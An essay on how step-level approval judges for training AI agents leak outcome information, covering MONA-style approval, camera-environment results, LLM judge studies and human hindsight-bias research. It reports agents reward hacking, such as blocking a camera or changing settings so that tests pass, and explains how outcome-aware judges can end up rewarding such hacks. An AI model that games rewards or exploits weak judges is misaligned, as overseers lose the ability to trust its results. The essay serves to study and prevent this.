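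In these tests, the approval came from a network trained in advance on the true rewards, which estimated how useful an action would be without waiting for its results. Decoupling also separates the rating from the effects of executing the action, because the overseer rates an action the agent may never have carried out, so there may be no real result to see. A frozen roll-out instead plays the rated action forward and rewards whatever follows, so the rating depends on the action's effects but not on the agent's later choices.

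### Six ways of building approval

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to build approval, including the frozen roll-out, "in roughly decreasing order of safety benefit". The idea behind this order is that making approval depend more on what the agent achieves in the environment raises the measured reward but weakens the protection.

| Source of approval | Reason for its place, from safest to least safe |
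|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves | An action earns approval only if it would help the overseer's own plan. This restricts the agent most, because the overseer must be able to complete the whole task. |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on | The overseer must see why the action helps but need not be able to finish the task. Judging a plan is usually easier than producing one. |
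| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team, makes the forecast | More strategies can earn approval, but the predictor may foresee that a hack will pay and not mention that it is a hack. |
| The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or for real, and uses the resulting reward | Hacks that the overseer would almost never complete earn nothing. The agent can still nudge the overseer into completing one unknowingly. |
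| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | A perfect simulator gives much the same incentives as ordinary RL. An imperfect one at least gives no reward for exploiting features of the real world that it leaves out. |
| The overseer watches the agent finish the real task and repeats ordinary RL's calculation | The method is now equivalent to ordinary RL and has no benefit. |

The order is based on argument, and most of it is untested. Farquhar and colleagues classify the ratings in their main experiments as overseer predictions of an action's usefulness. They present the frozen roll-out, in which the frozen model stands in for the overseer, as an example of what can go wrong when the overseer finishes the task. The equivalence in the last row follows from the algebra, so it needs no experiment. They leave comparing the methods in a realistic setting to future work.

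Some neighboring rows could plausibly change places. A market of skilled traders might reward a hidden signal that a careful person finishing the task would never act on, which would make the prediction less safe than the measured result. The ranking also depends on the overseer, since a person who knows that summaries may be slanted is harder to sway than a frozen model that accepts them as accurate.

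The table has no separate row for a judge that sees only the next observation. Such a judge may be close to an overseer who predicts an action's usefulness or to one who repeats ordinary RL's calculation, depending on how much the observation reveals.

### Learned approval in the camera environment

Heath (2026) studied how to build approval in the camera environment. In the original experiments, the researchers calculated exact approval from a policy that already did the task as intended. Heath replaced this with two simple logistic classifiers that took the time step, the state of the grid and the action as input. One estimated the probability of intended behavior and the other the probability of hacking, and the approval was the first estimate minus the second. An action with estimates of 0.6 and 0.1 would earn an approval of 0.5.

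The best learned version can be set beside the runs that the DeepMind team had released:

| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behavior | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL, released runs | 91.5% | 7.7% | About 1,000,000 |
| MONA with exact approval, released runs | 0.0% | 99.9% | About 1,000,000 |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% | 1,536 |

The agent with learned approval did not hack, but in about 88% of episodes it did not do the intended task either. Hacking also takes skill, so an agent that rarely pushes a single box into the hole may avoid the hack only because it cannot yet carry it out.

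All of Heath's runs with learned approval lasted between 768 and 3,072 steps. An episode can last 50 steps, so even the longest run may have covered only about 61 full-length episodes. Heath says that with more training, the agent might have learned either the task or the hack. The hacking rate of zero would be stronger evidence if ordinary RL already hacked often after 1,536 steps, but the 91.5% rate for ordinary RL comes from runs several hundred times longer. Most of the learned-approval results also come from a single random seed, so they do not show how much the outcome varies from run to run.

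Farquhar and colleagues had already used a test that avoids this problem. They started with an agent that always blocked the camera, and training with MONA and exact approval made it stop and do the intended task instead. This took about as many steps as an untrained agent needed to learn the task. If learned approval could also correct an agent that was already hacking, lack of skill would not explain the result.

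Even with longer runs, Heath's overseer would differ from a judge that watches for success, because one of the two classifiers was trained specifically to recognize hacking. Its training data therefore had to distinguish hacks from honest successes. Hindsight leakage does the most damage when nobody can tell the two apart and the hack looks like a good result. Heath's setup therefore tests whether a rough learned overseer can replace an exact one, and provides weaker evidence about what happens when the overseer rewards whatever worked. Heath leaves for future work the case where approval comes from actual roll-outs, with either the overseer or the agent finishing the task.

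### The experiment that is missing

Both studies vary how approval is computed, but neither trains an agent on ratings from a language-model judge that has seen the observation after an action. The frozen roll-out passes the outcome directly into the approval, which corresponds to a weight of $w=1$ in the example of the repair and the settings change. Heath's classifiers don't read the result when they rate an action. A language model that has seen the observation would probably give the outcome some weight between 0 and 1, and in the example the agent switched to the hack only above 0.59. Such a judge could also recognize a suspicious action and give it no credit for succeeding, which a roll-out score cannot do. The frozen roll-out therefore shows that hacking can return at $w=1$, but not how much of the outcome a judge can see before hacking returns.

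The closest training study is by Liu and colleagues. In training, their judge saw either the history up to the action or the whole trajectory, never just the next observation. They added its scores to an outcome reward, so the incentive that MONA removes was present throughout. Judges that saw the whole trajectory improved training when they answered a suitable question, but the study measured task success and the number of actions needed, not reward hacking. If an agent had found an undesired way to meet the success criterion, it would have counted as an improvement on these measures.

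Liang and others also trained on feedback that takes outcomes into account, but they did so to reduce sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. In their 2025 work, which Farquhar and colleagues cite, overseers see the simulated outcomes of an AI's actions. Sycophancy can succeed in a single step, so this training could reduce it and still increase the risk of multi-step hacking.

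Some developers already give judges the next observation. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026), which describes a way to train agents from the replies they receive, includes a prompt that shows a judge model the agent's response and the user reply or tool output that followed. According to the prompt, a successful tool output "generally means the assistant's action was appropriate". The prompt asks the judge to decide whether the new information could have improved the response and, if so, to write a short hint, rather than to rate approval. However, a step judge that applied this rule about successful outputs would credit the settings change in the coding example for the passing test run that followed.

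## How much do language-model judges change their ratings after seeing results?

Language-model judges can change their ratings a great deal after seeing results. Liu and colleagues had JEV, a model that answers questions with a choice or a score instead of text, rate 2,849 actions from 167 attempts at household tasks. They showed JEV more of each attempt in stages and ranked the actions within the attempt at each stage. Compared with its rank when JEV saw nothing after it, an action moved by an average of 1.95 places when JEV also saw the next observation, and by 3.30 places when JEV saw the whole attempt.

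The attempts had about 17 actions each. Shuffling 17 actions at random would move each one five to six places on average. Seeing a single observation led the judge to move actions about a third that far, and seeing the whole trajectory nearly three fifths. Some of this movement is probably noise, because a tiny change can swap two actions with almost equal scores. We could measure the noise by having JEV rate the same window twice. We also can't tell from the averages whether the new rankings were better, because that depends on what happened to particular actions.

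### An attempt to heat a mug

The household tasks come from ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent types commands such as "go to" and "take". In one attempt, the agent had to leave a heated mug in a cabinet. It put the mug there cold, took it out again, heated it in the microwave and put it back. JEV rated whether each action had made a useful contribution to the goal:

| Action, in order | Nothing after the action | Next observation | 25% of the remaining trajectory | Whole trajectory |
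|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look around a second time | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Put the cold mug in the cabinet | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Take the mug out again | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Go to the microwave | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| Open the microwave | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Heat the mug | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| Put the hot mug in the cabinet | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

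Putting the cold mug in the cabinet was a mistake, but JEV's rating of it rose from 0.79 to 0.90 after the next observation, which showed only that the mug was now in the cabinet. The rating fell when the window included more of what followed, but it ended at 0.60, still above the 0.50 for going to the microwave. The rating for opening the microwave fell from 0.20 to 0.18 after the next observation, rose to 0.66 when the window included the heating of the mug, and ended at 0.76.

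In this attempt, a short window made the ranking worse and a long one made it better. A developer who shows a judge one observation, as a compromise between showing none and showing all of them, may not get an intermediate rating.

The task asked for a heated mug, so a careful judge could have seen from the history alone that opening a microwave was useful and that storing a cold mug was not. Seeing the later steps seems to have helped JEV notice a dependency it had overlooked. Its forecast was poor here, and the results only partly corrected it, even though the question included the warning "Later success does not make an unnecessary detour useful."

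Other models failed to account for the same kind of dependency. Liu and colleagues collected 116 situations in which an agent stood at the destination holding an object that it still had to clean, heat or cool. They let agents continue from there, took the first action of each successful continuation, and asked six judges whether that action had helped. JEV's average rating rose from 0.41 when it saw only the history and the action to 0.59 when it saw the whole trajectory. The averages also rose for the other five judges, two of which were decision models like JEV and three of which were general language models set up to return scores. Liu and colleagues plot the rank shifts for these five judges but don't state averages, so the figures of 1.95 and 3.30 apply only to JEV.

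All 167 attempts also appear to have been successful. If so, JEV saw a good ending every time, and the experiment doesn't show how it would have rated the same action if a bad ending had followed.

### The question put to the judge

How the outcome enters a rating depends heavily on what the judge is asked. In a further test, Liu and colleagues used 462 attempts that each contained at least one milestone, an action that achieves a subgoal, and at least one action that changed nothing. The judge always saw the whole trajectory, with any explicit label of success removed. One question asked for the probability that the agent would complete the task after this action. The other asked whether the action had made a useful contribution. JEV's average ratings were:

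| Question | Milestones | Other actions | Actions that changed nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the task succeed? | 0.632 | 0.604 | 0.577 |
| Did the action help? | 0.659 | 0.440 | 0.298 |

Within a single attempt, milestones scored only 0.05 above useless actions on the question about success, but 0.36 above them on the question about contribution. Once an attempt is over, the question about success has the same answer for every action in it. If the agent eventually delivered the hot mug, success followed even the pointless second look around the room. The judge can usually tell how the attempt ended from the last observation, even without the success label. The answer to the question about contribution differs from action to action, and the judge can use later events as evidence for it.

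All six judges separated the two kinds of action better when Liu and colleagues asked about contribution rather than success. The contribution question, combined with the whole trajectory, also gave the best results when JEV's ratings were part of an agent's training reward. These are still hindsight ratings, however. Under a scheme meant to reward foresight, the success question would leak mostly the final result, and the contribution question would leak what the agent went on to do with each step.

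The judges still made many errors with full hindsight and the better question. For an attempt with four milestones, for example, Liu and colleagues counted how many were missing from the judge's four highest-rated actions. Decider v1.2, a decision model, missed 36.5% of milestones, and GPT Luna, a general language model, missed 54.1%.

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, also held the evidence fixed and changed the question. He inserted faults into correct agent runs and checked whether a 14-billion-parameter model flagged them. His measure, paired discrimination, is the share of faulty runs the judge flags minus the share of the original runs it flags. On faults that left the agent's final reply unchanged, a judge that saw every step scored 0.69 when told to assess only the reply and 1.00 when told to check each step, which shows that a judge can see evidence without fully using it.

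It is important to subtract the rate at which the judge flags clean runs. When Mohammadi showed the judge only the request and the final reply, it still flagged between 34% and 76% of cases for each of four types of fault that had no effect on the reply. The judge could not have detected these faults, so it must have a general tendency to flag runs.

A judge can also make the opposite error and excuse bad steps because the result was right. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), which compares typed decision models with ordinary language-model judges, lists this bias as "fallacy oversight", in which a judge ignores logical errors along the way and checks only whether the final result is correct. A step judge with this bias would reproduce the outcome reward in its ratings of individual actions.

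### Blame that moves towards later steps

Seeing results also affects judges that have to pick out one responsible step. In *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, He, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied 70 episodes in which coding agents searched a repository for the files they would need to change to fix a reported problem. The researchers kept the judge model and its instructions the same and varied only whether the judge could see the steps after the one it was scoring.

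When the judge could see later steps, its verdict moved to a later step in 59 episodes, stayed the same in 10 and moved to an earlier step in one. On a scale from 0 at the start of the episode to 1 at the end, the average shift was 0.537 (confidence interval 0.459 to 0.610), or almost 11 steps in a 20-step episode. He and colleagues repeated the test with two more judges on 23 of the episodes. All three judges' verdicts shifted in the same direction, by averages between 0.39 and 0.53, and the differences between judges could be due to chance.

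The main judge tended to choose steps where the right file turned up. When it could see everything, 90% of the steps it chose opened or revealed one of the files the agent was supposed to find, although only 41% of all steps did so. Among those steps, it favored late ones. A rule that always picks the last of them agreed with the judge in 24% of episodes, compared with about 5% for a random choice. The judge was therefore not just following this rule.

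He and colleagues call the shift a bias, on causal grounds. They define the effect of a step as the expected change in the outcome $Y$ if the agent had taken action $a'$ in place of $a$, given the history $h$ up to that point:

$$\theta(a,a')=\mathbb{E}\big[Y_{a'}-Y_{a}\mid h\big].$$

Later steps and the outcome are partly effects of the action, so holding them fixed while estimating what the action caused can create false associations, which statisticians call collider bias. For example, suppose an agent reads an unhelpful file and then finds the right one by a lucky search. A judge that knows the agent succeeded may give all the credit to the search and none to an early step that had raised the chance of success in most possible continuations.

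That argument shows how a judge who sees everything could go wrong, but not that the judge in this experiment did. Checking this requires the true effect of each step, which He and colleagues tried to measure by rebuilding the agent's situation at selected points and running it forward again. They ran 1,901 of these continuations, but none of the 190 estimated effects was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Most of the measurable variation came from differences between tasks. Without true effects for comparison, He and colleagues could not determine whether the judge's earlier or later choices were closer to the truth, so they claim only that what the judge can see changes its verdict.

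This result is enough to show hindsight leakage, and it also shows that later evidence can shift ratings in different directions. In the mug example, it raised the credit for preparatory steps such as opening the microwave, while here it moved the verdict towards the end of the episode. A judge that rates every step can credit preparation, but one that must name a single step may choose the most conspicuous one.

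### Judges that know the correct answer

In another group of studies, only some judges see the correct answer to the task. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) collected 184 failures by teams of AI agents working on questions that required web searches or files. Three experts marked the agent and the step responsible for each failure. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, then tried to identify the agent and step in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading step by step and stopping at the first mistake, or repeatedly choosing the half of the log it judged to contain the mistake.

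In the paper's table, the correct answer usually improved accuracy, though the text says it did so in every case. The table covers three ways of reading the logs and two kinds of team, automatically generated and hand-built, which gives six comparisons for agents and six for steps. With the answer, GPT-4o was better at naming the right agent in all six, by 1.7 to 15.5 percentage points. Its accuracy at naming the exact step rose in three comparisons, fell in two and stayed the same in one. The largest gain for steps, from 15.3% to 25.5%, came from reading step by step in the automatically generated teams. The two losses were below two points, which is a handful of logs at most.

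These gains seem to reflect information rather than bias, since a judge that knows the right answer can tell when an agent's approach won't work. But the experts worked from complete logs of attempts they knew had failed, so their labels are hindsight ratings too. A judge that knows the answer may agree with them more often partly because both are rating in hindsight. The experts found the work hard, and marked between 15% and 30% of their own labels as uncertain on the first pass.

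In the same table, GPT-4o found the exact step least often when it read the whole log at once, including the aftermath. In the automatically generated teams, it found the step 12.5% of the time even when given the correct answer to the task, while choosing a step at random would have succeeded 19.1% of the time. The paper attributes this to models' difficulty in picking out one detail in a long text. When any guess within five steps of the mistake counted as correct, reading the whole log did best in the hand-built teams, with 43.1% against 33.6% for reading step by step. The full log therefore helped GPT-4o find roughly where the mistake was, but not the exact step. Newer models handle long texts better, so the low percentages probably don't describe current judges.

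*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) compares judges with and without access to results. Software tasks have no reference answer, so in one condition the judge receives the test suite's pass or fail results instead. In the other, it receives only the record of the run and, in some cases, information from replaying it. *Counsel* (2026), a dataset of judgments on individual agent steps, gives its judge only what the agent knew, the tools it had and what it produced at that step. It leaves out later steps because a judge commenting while the agent is still working would not have them.

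A judge can score well in such studies without checking the step it blames. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined a benchmark whose makers created failures by inserting an error at one step of a run. In the records of one agent, ALFAgent, the written reasoning stopped right after the inserted error in 310 of 311 cases. A rule that picks the last step with any reasoning therefore finds the error almost every time without using the content of that reasoning.

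Judges that Xu and Gao fine-tuned on the benchmark's labels learned to depend on this accident. They scored between 99.7% and 100%, compared with 58.8% for GPT-4.1, which had no such training. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the steps after the error, without changing the error itself, the fine-tuned judges' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points. GPT-4.1 lost 4 points and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9. This route to hindsight leakage differs from those in the mug example because the fine-tuned judges relied on a feature of the aftermath that had no bearing on whether the action was good. The result suggests that developers who train judges on complete trajectories should test whether the ratings change when they alter the aftermath.

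### Tests of hindsight bias

None of these experiments required the judge to recover the view it had before it knew the outcome, which is the task in tests of hindsight bias. The most detailed recent test on language models, *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026), used 90 everyday situations with two possible outcomes each. In an invented example of the same kind, a man leaves his umbrella at home and either gets wet or buys a new one.

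Jhang asked for the probability of each outcome under four conditions, always in a fresh conversation:

- The model knows only the situation and makes a forecast.
- The model learns that the outcome occurred, and must set it aside and reconstruct a forecast "from the situation alone".
- The model learns that the outcome occurred and answers the same reconstruction question, without the instruction to set it aside.
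- The model learns that the outcome occurred and answers the original forecasting question, for which the right answer is now close to 100%.

Write $F(O_k)$ for the forecast of outcome $k$ and $H(O_k)$ for the reconstruction with the instruction to ignore the outcome. The measure of hindsight bias is the average difference over the two outcomes:

$$b=\tfrac12\sum_{k=1}^{2}\big[H(O_k)-F(O_k)\big].$$

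A model with hindsight bias would have a positive $b$. If it gave the man a 60% chance of getting wet in advance and claimed afterwards that it would have said 70%, that outcome would contribute ten points. $b$ was negative in all four model setups that Jhang formally tested for it, so the models overcorrected slightly when told to ignore an outcome. By his adjusted bounds, the reconstructed forecasts were lower than the real ones by at least 1.2 points for GPT-6.1 Sol, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, and 0.3 and 2.4 for Gemini 3.8 Flash at its low and high settings.

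Jhang had registered a test for a positive shift, so he treats the negative shifts as descriptive. He doesn't settle on a cause. The models may have seen the situations in training, since the items are public, and the unusual wording of the reconstruction question may itself have lowered the answers.

The instruction to ignore the outcome lowered the reconstructed forecasts in two of the setups, by 3.93 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and by 0.85 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash at the high setting. Both differences are below the 5 points that Jhang chose beforehand as the smallest effect worth caring about.

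These shifts are far smaller than the rise from 0.20 to 0.76 for opening the microwave, but the two tasks are hard to compare. Jhang's models estimated the probability of a familiar event, and the question explicitly stated which fact to disregard. A step judge rates whether an action was useful, often in a less familiar technical setting, and the result is mixed in with the rest of its input. The small hindsight bias on questions about umbrellas is therefore weak evidence that a judge of code edits would show little hindsight leakage.

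Earlier work found models more susceptible. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) ran 30,000 tests on 20 models for 30 biases, including hindsight bias. Each test gave a model two versions of a management decision that differed only in the element meant to trigger the bias. Each of the 30 biases appeared in at least some of the models.

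Their score is less informative about the size of a bias. It is the difference between the two answers' distances from a reference value, divided by the larger distance. If one answer matches its reference exactly, the score is the same whether the other is off by 10 points or 100. Jhang also cites Matsuura and colleagues (2026), who compared clinical timelines and found that models' judgments shifted with the outcome in a way consistent with hindsight bias.

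### Telling bias from better information

The revision that an unbiased judge makes after seeing a result can be large. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 70% chance that the edit to the sorting function is correct. It expects a correct edit to pass the tests 95% of the time and a faulty one to pass 30% of the time. By Bayes' rule, its belief after a pass should be

$$\frac{0.7\times0.95}{0.7\times0.95+0.3\times0.30}\approx0.88,$$

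and after a failure

$$\frac{0.7\times0.05}{0.7\times0.05+0.3\times0.70}\approx0.14.$$

The two ratings differ by 0.74, and all of that difference comes from information rather than bias. So neither JEV's large changes nor the shift that He and colleagues measured is evidence of bias on its own. Most of the studies above compare a judge who knows more with one who knows less, so their results mix the effects of bias and information.

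To separate them, an experimenter has to hold the decision fixed and vary only luck, in a case where the judge knows the odds. Imagine that the tests run on a faulty server that reports a failure in one run out of five, whatever the code does, and a pass in the other four. The history includes this fact. The probability of a reported pass is now 0.8 for a correct edit and 0.8 for a faulty one, so the judge's belief should stay at

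$$\frac{0.7\times0.8}{0.7\times0.8+0.3\times0.8}=0.70$$

after either result. If the judge rates the edit higher after a pass than after a failure, the whole gap is outcome bias.

The Inverse Scaling Prize, a 2022 contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones, gave an award to a related task called hindsight neglect. The model read the odds of a bet that a person had taken and how it turned out, then said whether taking the bet had been the right decision. A bet with a 90% chance of losing $500 and a 10% chance of winning $10 is a bad one even if the person wins. Larger models of the time were more likely than smaller ones to answer according to the result. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 had reversed this trend.

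Because the prompt stated the odds, the result carried no information about the decision, as the test requires. But in all of the prompt's solved examples, the good bets had won and the bad bets had lost, so a model could reasonably have concluded that the question was about results. The larger models may therefore have erred by following the examples too closely. GPT-4's success does not show that it would ignore luck when rating an agent's action in a long log without stated odds.

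Experiments with human raters suggest that even the direction of the effect is hard to predict when the agent being judged is an AI. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, found that people blamed an AI agent less when it caused harm than when it got lucky and caused none. They also thought the harmful agent knew less. This complicates any such test because raters may use the result to work out what the agent knew. If a judge gives a higher rating because it assumes that an agent whose gamble paid off had a good reason to take it, the higher rating is an inference rather than a bias. The history must therefore state what the agent knew as well as the odds.

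An experimenter could test a step judge on both the informative version and the random version, keeping the edit and the log the same except for the note about the faulty server. Suppose the ratings after a pass and a failure differed by 0.80 in the informative version and by 0.10 in the random one. If luck affects the ratings about equally in both, roughly 0.10 of the 0.80 would be bias and the remaining 0.70 would be a response to evidence.

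## How close is the parallel with human hindsight bias?

Hindsight bias in people closely resembles the effect in step judges, but its causes and harm are less similar. People, like step judges, rate the same decision differently once they know how it turned out, and telling them to ignore the result often doesn't help. But some of the human causes, such as misremembering one's own forecast, have no obvious counterpart in a model that reads a log once.

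Psychologists distinguish hindsight bias from outcome bias. Hindsight bias is judging an outcome to have been more predictable once it is known. A reviewer shows it by seeing the sorting fix fail and insisting that anyone could have predicted the failure. Outcome bias is judging a decision as better or worse because of how it turned out, even when what could be known beforehand was the same. A reviewer who accepts that the fix had a 70% chance of working, but calls it a bad decision because it failed, shows outcome bias.

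### Four endings for one war

Baruch Fischhoff published the founding experiment on hindsight bias in 1975, in a paper that a medical journal later reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). Students in Israel read a short account of a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and used it to estimate how likely each of four endings had been. One group was not told how the war ended. The other four groups each read a version whose last sentence stated a different ending as fact.

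| Ending | Average estimate, no ending given | Average estimate, this ending given |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

The British won, so three of the four groups believed something false, but their estimates rose too. Fischhoff repeated the test with a near-riot in Atlanta and two therapy cases. Estimates rose in all 24 comparisons, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The outcome students believed also changed which facts seemed important to them. The account mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale of relevance, students who believed in a British victory gave this fact 5.78, and those who believed in a Gurkha victory gave it 4.11. JEV similarly rated opening the microwave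 as more useful after seeing the agent heat the mug.

Fischhoff concedes that such changes could be legitimate learning. A reader who hears that the Gurkhas won might reasonably conclude that mountain fighting hurts a lowland army more than he had thought. So the 10.8-point change doesn't prove bias, and neither does a higher rating from a judge that has seen a test pass.

His next two experiments are stronger evidence because their questions had a right answer. In one, students who had read an ending were asked to answer as they would have without knowing it, so their estimates should have matched those of the group with no ending. Their estimates for the reported ending were still 9.2 points too high on average. In the other, students guessed what uninformed students had answered, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high.

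Replications have had mixed results. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen and colleagues, 2021) repeated the experiment on ignoring the ending with 890 participants and found an average Cohen's d of 0.60. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual answers. If answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.60 puts the average hindsight answer above about 73% of foresight answers. *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with 431 people in Brazil, found no significant difference and estimated d at 0.12. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, lists another failed replication, by Pinto in 2024. The title and finding of Pinto's study are so similar to those of Seda and colleagues that the two studies may share participants.

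A 2004 meta-analysis by Guilbault and colleagues covered 95 studies of hindsight bias and found a moderate average effect (d of about 0.39). The failure in Brazil suggests that the effect may depend on the materials or the population.

### The same operation with two results

In Fischhoff's experiments, knowing the ending changed the probabilities people estimated. A result could also directly affect how someone rates a decision, even when they know the odds. Baron and Hershey (1988) isolated this effect in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* by telling participants the odds.

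In one of Baron and Hershey's cases, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. Twenty students rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all matched pairs of cases, the gap averaged 0.70. Each student rated both versions, and many said they had remembered their first answer and repeated it, so the design probably understates the effect. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether the outcome should affect the rating. Seven said it should not, but they still showed the bias.

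The students might have suspected that a physician knew more than the description stated, so Baron and Hershey also used gambles on a fair roulette wheel. In one, a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. Only luck varied between the cases, as in the step-judge test with the faulty server. On a scale from −30 to 30, ratings of the choice to gamble averaged 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. Ratings of the choice to take the $200 averaged 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

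Their last experiment put the result in conflict with the quality of the decision. Participants imagined another student choosing between two decks of cards, where drawing a red card would win $20 for both the participant and the student. One deck had 26 red and 26 black cards, and nobody knew the mix in the other. The student drew from the unknown deck first and then switched to the known one. Switching is sensible after a black card but a mistake after a red one, because a red card suggests that the unknown deck has more red cards than black.

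When the student won both draws, 13 participants became more willing to let the student choose for them and one became less willing. When the student lost both, three became more willing and 12 became less willing. The participants thus put more trust in the student who had reasoned worse. A step judge with this bias would rate the poorer action higher.

*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a failure (d = 1.10). When the patient made the decision, d was 0.77. These effects are larger than the original ones, perhaps partly because nobody had an earlier answer to repeat.

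Most of these participants thought that the outcome should count. Only 44 said that it should not, and their ratings also differed between success and failure (d = 0.64, confidence interval 0.21 to 1.08). It is less clear that the majority were making a mistake by their own standards, since they thought it was right to use the outcome. Their ratings would still leak outcome information into a training scheme that requires judgments based on foresight.

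Neither study included a version without an outcome, so it is unclear whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them. A developer would want to know this when deciding whether to show a judge the results.

### Doctors and jurors

Professional experience doesn't reliably protect raters from hindsight bias. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 practicing anesthesiologists to judge the care in 21 cases where a patient was harmed. Each case had a second version that differed only in the severity of the injury, with a temporary injury made permanent or a permanent one made temporary. The share of ratings that called the care appropriate fell by about 30 percentage points when the injury was changed to permanent, and rose by about as much when it was changed to temporary.

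Other physicians have responded much less to outcomes. In a survey based on malpractice cases, primary care physicians and specialists said whether a patient should have gone to a specialist. Changing the patient's symptoms affected their answers substantially, but changing the outcome barely did. The outcome may have mattered less because the question was about one specific choice rather than the care as a whole.

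Kamin and Rachlinski ran a legal experiment on hindsight bias in 1995. Some participants decided in advance whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Others acted as jurors after a flood and decided whether the city had been negligent in not taking that precaution. About three quarters of the first group thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the expense, but a majority of the jurors found the city negligent. The two groups answered different questions, which may explain some of the gap. The questions are legally related, though, because negligence depends on what a reasonable person would have done at the time.

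Actual trials rarely allow a comparison between judgments made with and without knowledge of the outcome. *Looking Backward and Forward* (2016), a review of hindsight research, describes a 2012 case in which an Italian court sentenced a group of scientists and a former official to six years in prison for failing to warn the public of a deadly earthquake. The review suggests that the court expected them to have known more than they could have. An appeal court later acquitted the scientists. No second court judged the same advice before the earthquake, so nobody can say how much of the first verdict came from hindsight.

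### Memory, sense-making and motive

One explanation of hindsight bias is that learning the outcome overwrites what people knew before. When they try to recall a forecast, they may have to reconstruct it from knowledge that now includes the outcome. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth had students estimate the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Mao. Weeks or months later, for events they believed had happened, the students remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had.

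In *Hindsight bias through knowledge updating*, Kreis, Hermann and colleagues (2025) set out to replicate a 2023 finding that hindsight bias can occur even when people never learn the answer. In the 2023 study, people's recalled estimates shifted after they learned facts about other objects of the same kind, and their estimates for new objects improved. For example, someone who guessed the population of Lyon and then learned the populations of other French cities might remember the guess as closer to the truth than it was. If knowledge updating causes this shift, hindsight bias is partly a by-product of useful learning.

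Fischhoff favored sense-making as the explanation. On this account, a reader who learns the ending fits everything else into a story that leads to it, often without noticing, and other endings become harder to imagine. He compared this to solving a maze backwards, which hides the places where one could have got lost. Sense-making would explain why knowing the ending changed how important individual facts seemed, and why students could not undo its influence when asked.

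Motives may also contribute. It is flattering to believe that one would have known all along, and a disappointment may be easier to bear if it seems inevitable. *Hindsight bias in depression* reports two experiments in which people imagined everyday events that ended well or badly. Those with more depressive symptoms judged the bad endings, but not the good ones, to be more foreseeable and inevitable. A wish for comfort does not explain this result very well, because seeing a bad event as foreseeable can also lead to self-blame.

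### What helps people judge without the outcome

Warnings have done little to reduce hindsight bias in people. Fischhoff's instruction to ignore the ending reduced the effect only from 10.8 to 9.2 points, which was not a statistically significant difference. Kamin and Rachlinski warned a third group of jurors about hindsight and asked them to consider how else events could have gone, but found no significant improvement.

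Considering alternatives has worked better in some other settings. Arkes and colleagues reported in 1988 that neuropsychologists showed less hindsight bias about a diagnosis when they had to give a reason for each possible diagnosis. But Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker found in 2002 that asking people to list many ways an event could have turned out differently strengthened the bias, while asking for a few did not. People apparently took their difficulty in producing a long list as a sign that the event had been inevitable. Aiyer and colleagues also cite work by Sezer and others in which outcome bias shrank when raters first had to attend to the decision-maker's intentions.

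Withholding the outcome is more dependable. AHRQ PSNet, a patient-safety site run by a US government health agency, advises keeping the patient's outcome from reviewers who classify diagnostic mistakes. This works only if someone can remove the outcome from the record before the reviewer reads it.

A person who has read the outcome can't unlearn it, but a developer can avoid this problem with a language model by sending the same case without the outcome to a fresh copy. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) compared this kind of blinding with instructions to ignore information, using decisions about people whose race and gender were either stated or removed. Telling GPT-4.1 to answer as if it did not know these facts increased the average gap between its answers and those it gave with the facts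 removed, from 3.85 to 9.24 on a log-odds scale. Giving a model the answer of its blinded copy brought its decisions close to that answer.

A result differs from race or gender because it usually carries information about the action. When asked to set an outcome aside, the newer models that Jhang tested came within a few points of their own forecasts. So the fact that warnings fail in people is a reason to test such an instruction on a step judge, but not to assume that it will fail.

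### Where the comparison breaks down

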